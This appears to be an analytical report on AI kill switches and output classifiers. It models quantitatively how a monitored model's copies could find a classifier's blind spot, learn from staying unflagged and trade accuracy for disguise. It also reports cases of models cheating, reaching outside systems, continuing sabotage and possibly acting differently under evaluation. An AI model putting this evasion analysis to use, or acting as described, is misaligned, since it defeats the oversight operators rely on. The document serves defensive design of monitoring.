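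Someone has to control the switch at each level, and it need not be the model's developer. Control Room is a simple case because OpenAI runs the model, the monitor and the servers, and each alarm identifies the job to stop. A harder case is an agent that has left its environment without its developer's knowledge. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping it may take several broader switches and more coordination. Whoever orders the stop must find out where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked.

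When the classifier flags an output, the narrowest effective stop is usually obvious. If the classifier misses the output, that stop can be harder to identify, because the first warning may come from a victim or a network operator who knows which systems the agent has reached but not which job it belongs to.

Lawmakers have begun to ask for switches of this kind. In August 2026 they were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Feldgoise and colleagues cite the text of the AI Kill Switch Act, a Senate bill and an order by California's governor. They write that such proposals would require a way to rapidly interrupt an AI system or restrict any of its activity that contributes to an ongoing harmful incident, and that some would let government officials order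 its use. The Act was still a proposal in mid-November. Requiring a switch would make failures like the one in September less likely if the requirement included regular tests, but it would not improve a classifier's ability to detect when the switch is needed.

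## How a governed model's position compares with these cases

In most of these cases, the evader could try again after a failure, which a governed model might not be able to do. The table compares the cases with a governed model whose run ends the first time it is flagged.

| Case | Access to the classifier | Feedback | Tries | Cost of a failed try | Relation between attacker and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
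| Spam filters | Decisions only | Pass or block for each message | Median of 9,000 to 261,000 | Almost none | None |
| Image services | Decisions only | An answer to each query | Often hundreds to thousands per picture | A rejected query or a lost account | None |
| Transfer between image classifiers | None, but full access to another model | None during the search | One per altered picture | None in the experiments | Often the same base, architecture or training data |
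| Language models that share mistakes | None | None | No search | None | Overlapping training data, sometimes the same developer |
| Training against a reward model | Scores only | A score for each reply | At least 700,000 in one run | A lower reward | Both language models, sometimes from one family |
| Testers of Anthropic's classifiers | Replies and blocks | Every block, sometimes a grade | 198,000 to 695,000 per system | A blocked reply | None |
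| Governed model under a strict trigger | None | Only that it is still running | Until the first flag | Loss of the session, the job or every copy | Often the same developer |

OpenAI's research jobs come closest to the last row, because a flag there can end the whole job.

A governed model in the spammer's position could send very few queries before one was flagged. At least half of the queries in the attacks on image classifiers raised flags, and at that rate the chance of sending ten without a flag is 1 in 1,024. The spammer can also open another account, whereas a governed model usually depends on a user or the operator to start a new session.

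The transfer experiments are closer to a governed model's position because the attacks need no queries, but the attacker had a related model's gradients and time to use them. In the row on shared mistakes, a governed model corresponds to one of the models studied.

The reward-model row describes the developer's training algorithm more than it describes the model. A governed model is in that position only if the developer lets flags influence training.

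### What a governed model has that the testers lacked

Anthropic's testers could influence the model's text only through prompts. A governed model writes the text itself, so it needs no prompt that might reveal a disguise. The model may also be related to its classifier, but this helps it choose outputs only if it can predict the classifier's mistakes.

Developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which gives the model many tries at evading the classifier. Because the copies have the same weights, they may make similar choices without communicating, so perhaps not many of those tries would be different.

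Some models' training data may include descriptions of their classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues published which Claude models their classifiers derive from and how the system combines its scores, and later models could have been trained on that paper. Such descriptions explain how developers built a classifier but not which texts it scores too low. Keeping them secret would make it harder for outside researchers to find faults in the classifiers.

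### What it loses by being stopped

A flag that ends the session also ends the search, because most models start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Copies of a model might still pass results to each other through files and messages. An operator can restrict these channels, but agents that work in teams often need them.

Disguise also reduces accuracy. In Cunningham and colleagues' test, the model answered about 66% of questions correctly without disguise and 32% under the less damaging disguise. Suppose, for illustration, that this disguise raises the chance of getting past the classifier from 5% to 50%. The chance that an output both passes and is correct then depends on how many correct steps it needs.

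| Correct steps needed | Plain output | Disguised output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 16% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

With these numbers, disguise helps the model on tasks of up to three steps and hurts it on longer ones. The cutoff would be higher if a more capable model lost less accuracy.

### Ten harmful outputs in a row

Suppose a governed model needs ten harmful outputs to pass a classifier that catches 95% of them. If misses are independent, the probability is

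0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

or about 1 in 10 trillion. But a classifier may have a blind spot, meaning a kind of output that it always misses. If one blind spot accounts for all its misses and the ten outputs are all of the same kind, the first result settles the other nine, and all ten pass with a probability of 5%.

An average of 95% on a test set is consistent with both cases. The chance that a whole run of outputs passes depends on how much the miss rate varies between kinds of output. If M is the miss rate for the kind the model produces, the chance that all ten outputs pass is the average of M¹⁰, which can be far larger than the average miss rate raised to the tenth power.

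For cases in between, one can assume that M follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. If its average is 5% and the correlation between the results for two outputs of the same kind is ρ, the chance that k outputs all pass is the product of

(a + i) / (a + b + i), for i from 0 to k − 1

where a = 0.05·(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = 0.95·(1 − ρ)/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | All ten pass | The tenth passes if the first nine did |
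|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
| 0.1 | 3 in a million | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 91% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

The last column shows how much a model could learn just from the fact that it is still running. An operator can hide the classifier's scores and reasons, but can't easily hide that the model hasn't been shut down. Even at a correlation of 0.1, nine passes in a row would be good evidence that the model had found a weak spot in the classifier.

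### Fifty copies and one flag

Now suppose 50 copies each try once, and a flag stops only the copy that raised it. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one harmful output passes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If the copies instead act one at a time and the first flag stops them all, the probability that any attempt passes is 5%, because the first one has to pass.

| Misses | What a flag stops | Chance that any output passes | Average number that pass |
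|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The flagged copy | 92% | 2.5 |
| Independent | Every copy | 5% | 0.05 |
| One blind spot | The flagged copy | 5% | 2.5 |
| One blind spot | Every copy | 5% | 2.5 |

Stopping every copy is very effective against independent misses but doesn't help against a blind spot, where either every copy raises a flag or none does. The 92% is also an upper estimate, since copies of one model tend to produce similar outputs. Under the same beta distribution, it falls to 58% at a correlation of 0.1 and to 20% at 0.5, although the average number of outputs that pass stays at 2.5.

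The 5% figure holds only if the stop takes effect before the next copy acts. If the 50 attempts are evenly spaced over an hour, they are 72 seconds apart, so a stop that takes 35 seconds is fast enough. If the copies keep running while staff spend 30 minutes checking the flag, another 25 attempts go ahead. The chance that at least one of the 26 attempts passes is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%.

### Making a wide stop affordable

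The arithmetic is a reason to stop every copy, but false alarms would then cause much more downtime. Suppose each of the 50 copies produces 1,000 harmless outputs a day, the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, and a restart takes ten minutes. The classifier would raise about 50 false alarms per day of running time. Each copy would lose about 0.7% of its time if a false alarm stopped only the flagged copy, and about 26% if it stopped all 50.

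One compromise is to stop the flagged copy at once and the others only after a second classifier confirms the flag. Suppose the second classifier confirms 90% of correct flags and 1% of false ones. A harmful attempt then passes 5% of the time, stops everything 85.5% of the time, and stops only its own copy 9.5% of the time. The chance that any attempt passes before everything stops is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.855) ≈ 5.5%

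This is hardly worse than 5%, and false alarms stop everything only about once every two days. The calculation assumes that confirmation is immediate and that the second classifier's errors are independent. If the second classifier never confirmed one kind of harm, the other copies would keep running, and the risk for that kind would return to as much as 92%.

Restarting can also take much longer than ten minutes. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

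An operator also needs to know where every copy is running. OpenAI connected Control Room to every research job that runs a model, including jobs that only process data. If a wide stop missed some jobs, the copies in those jobs would get more tries at evading the classifier.

### Classifiers that fail differently

If a classifier has a blind spot, the operator needs a second classifier that doesn't share it. There is only weak evidence that the obvious approach, choosing one from a different lineage, works. Jha found that no method of choosing a panel of monitors for diversity beat using the best single monitor.

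Agreement among several models is also weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. So an operator should not treat an output as safe just because several classifiers passed it.

Adding a different kind of safeguard may help more than adding another language model, as simple text patterns did in Yang's test, but this is not guaranteed. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards of several kinds around the same language model. The harmful requests that got past one safeguard largely got past the others too. The overlap was about as large as between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Much of it arose because some requests were easier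 to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard.

Each additional classifier also adds false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from each safeguard's separate results that the combined system would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. Together, their safeguards were much stricter than any company could accept, and a trigger that stopped every copy would be stricter still. If two classifiers each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless outputs and either can stop the model, the combined rate is between 0.1% and 0.2%. Returning it to 0.1% requires raising the thresholds, which loses some of the gain from adding the second classifier.

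An operator choosing between a related classifier and an unrelated one should therefore set both to the same false-alarm rate and compare how many of this model's harmful outputs each one misses.

### Reading more and revealing less

A classifier that reads an output together with everything before it can recognise harm that builds up over several steps. This takes more computing. Rereading a session of T turns from the start after every turn means reading

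1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2

turns in total, or 5,050 for a session of 100 turns. Cunningham and colleagues avoid most of this by storing the classifier's computations on earlier text and reusing them. The operator still has to process more of users' conversations, and in a long autonomous session the model itself wrote much of the context.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when a monitor had access only to models' actions, recent models evaded it more often than earlier ones did. Monitors can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this helps only if the reasoning reflects what the model will do.

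Giving no reasons for a flag keeps the model from learning much. If an attempt passes 5% of the time, finding out whether it passed provides on average

−0.05·log₂ 0.05 − 0.95·log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

of information. Naming one of 16 categories of harm could add up to 4 bits, and a score with 1,000 possible values about 10.

This silence harms people. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, about 99% of flags were false, so nearly everyone who got no explanation would have done nothing wrong. They couldn't correct the mistake or learn how to avoid it. An operator can reduce this harm by giving reasons to staff, or to users who appeal, while keeping those reasons out of the conversation and any files the model can read.

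None of these measures can make a classifier catch every harmful output. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that under cryptographic assumptions no efficient filter can catch every harmful output of every possible language model, though its proof uses contrived models.

### What human reviewers can catch

Human review is better at correcting false alarms than at finding misses. If staff need 30 minutes for each of 50 false alarms a day, they spend 25 hours on them, which is the work of more than three people. Pausing all the copies during each check would also be impractical, because they would be idle about half the time. If a second classifier screened the alarms first, staff would see one false alarm every two days, and it would be practical to keep all the copies paused while they checked it.

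Misses are harder to find because nothing brings them to a reviewer's attention. In the example, about one unflagged output in two million is harmful. A reviewer reading one output a minute would need, on average, about 33,000 hours, or some 17 years of full-time work, to find a harmful one. Reviewing outputs that scored just below the threshold is more efficient, but outputs in a blind spot may score far below it.

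### Ability without a disposition to evade

These comparisons concern whether a governed model could evade the classifier. They don't cover whether it would try, and people disagree about how much the ability matters if it wouldn't.

Let d be the probability that a model deliberately attempts something harmful in a session, and let a be the probability that the attempt gets past the classifier. The risk per session is then d·a, so the value of a hardly matters if d is practically zero.

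Some evidence suggests that d is low. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four advanced models work as research assistants in simulations of an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research, and confirmed no case of sabotage. AISI again detected no unprompted sabotage in later tests that included Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Models may hold back even when told to misbehave. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of the runs in which AISI told it to try to leave an isolated test environment.

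Those who put disposition first can also argue that the ability can't be removed without making the model less useful, because a model that writes well can express the same thing in many ways. Training can change what a model tends to do, so effort may be better spent there than on wide stops. False alarms from wide stops are certain to do damage, and the harm the stops are meant to prevent did not appear in these tests.

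A model's ability to evade the classifier may still matter even if researchers have never seen it try, because a clean record is limited evidence. If they see no attempts in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a model that runs 100,000 sessions a day would make 300 attempts a day, and a classifier that misses 5% of attempts would let 15 through.

Measuring d is also hard in real use. The operator sees only the attempts that the classifier catches, which occur at a rate of d·(1 − a). A rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that the model rarely tries and usually gets caught, or that it tries ten times as often and gets caught a tenth as often per attempt. Greater ability therefore makes disposition harder to measure. This problem is smaller in a simulation, where researchers can inspect everything the model did, but the model may notice that it is in one.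 *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that a model could appear cooperative in testing and resist shutdown once in use. Because of this risk, Souly and colleagues tested whether their models could distinguish evaluations from real use.

A model's disposition also depends on the situation. In the tests where AISI found no spontaneous sabotage, most models sometimes continued sabotage that was already under way. A model may also break rules without any hostile aim. AISI describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Training against a classifier can lead to evasion even if the model has no disposition to sabotage or break rules.

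Much of the disagreement is about whether good behaviour in tests carries over to real work. Disposition probably affects expected harm more than the classifier does, because d could be a thousand times higher in one model than in another, while a classifier that catches 95% of attempts reduces the harm by a factor of 20. But a shutdown trigger is needed only once the model produces something harmful, so an operator deciding how far to rely on it has to assume the model has done so and estimate how likely the classifier is to miss it.
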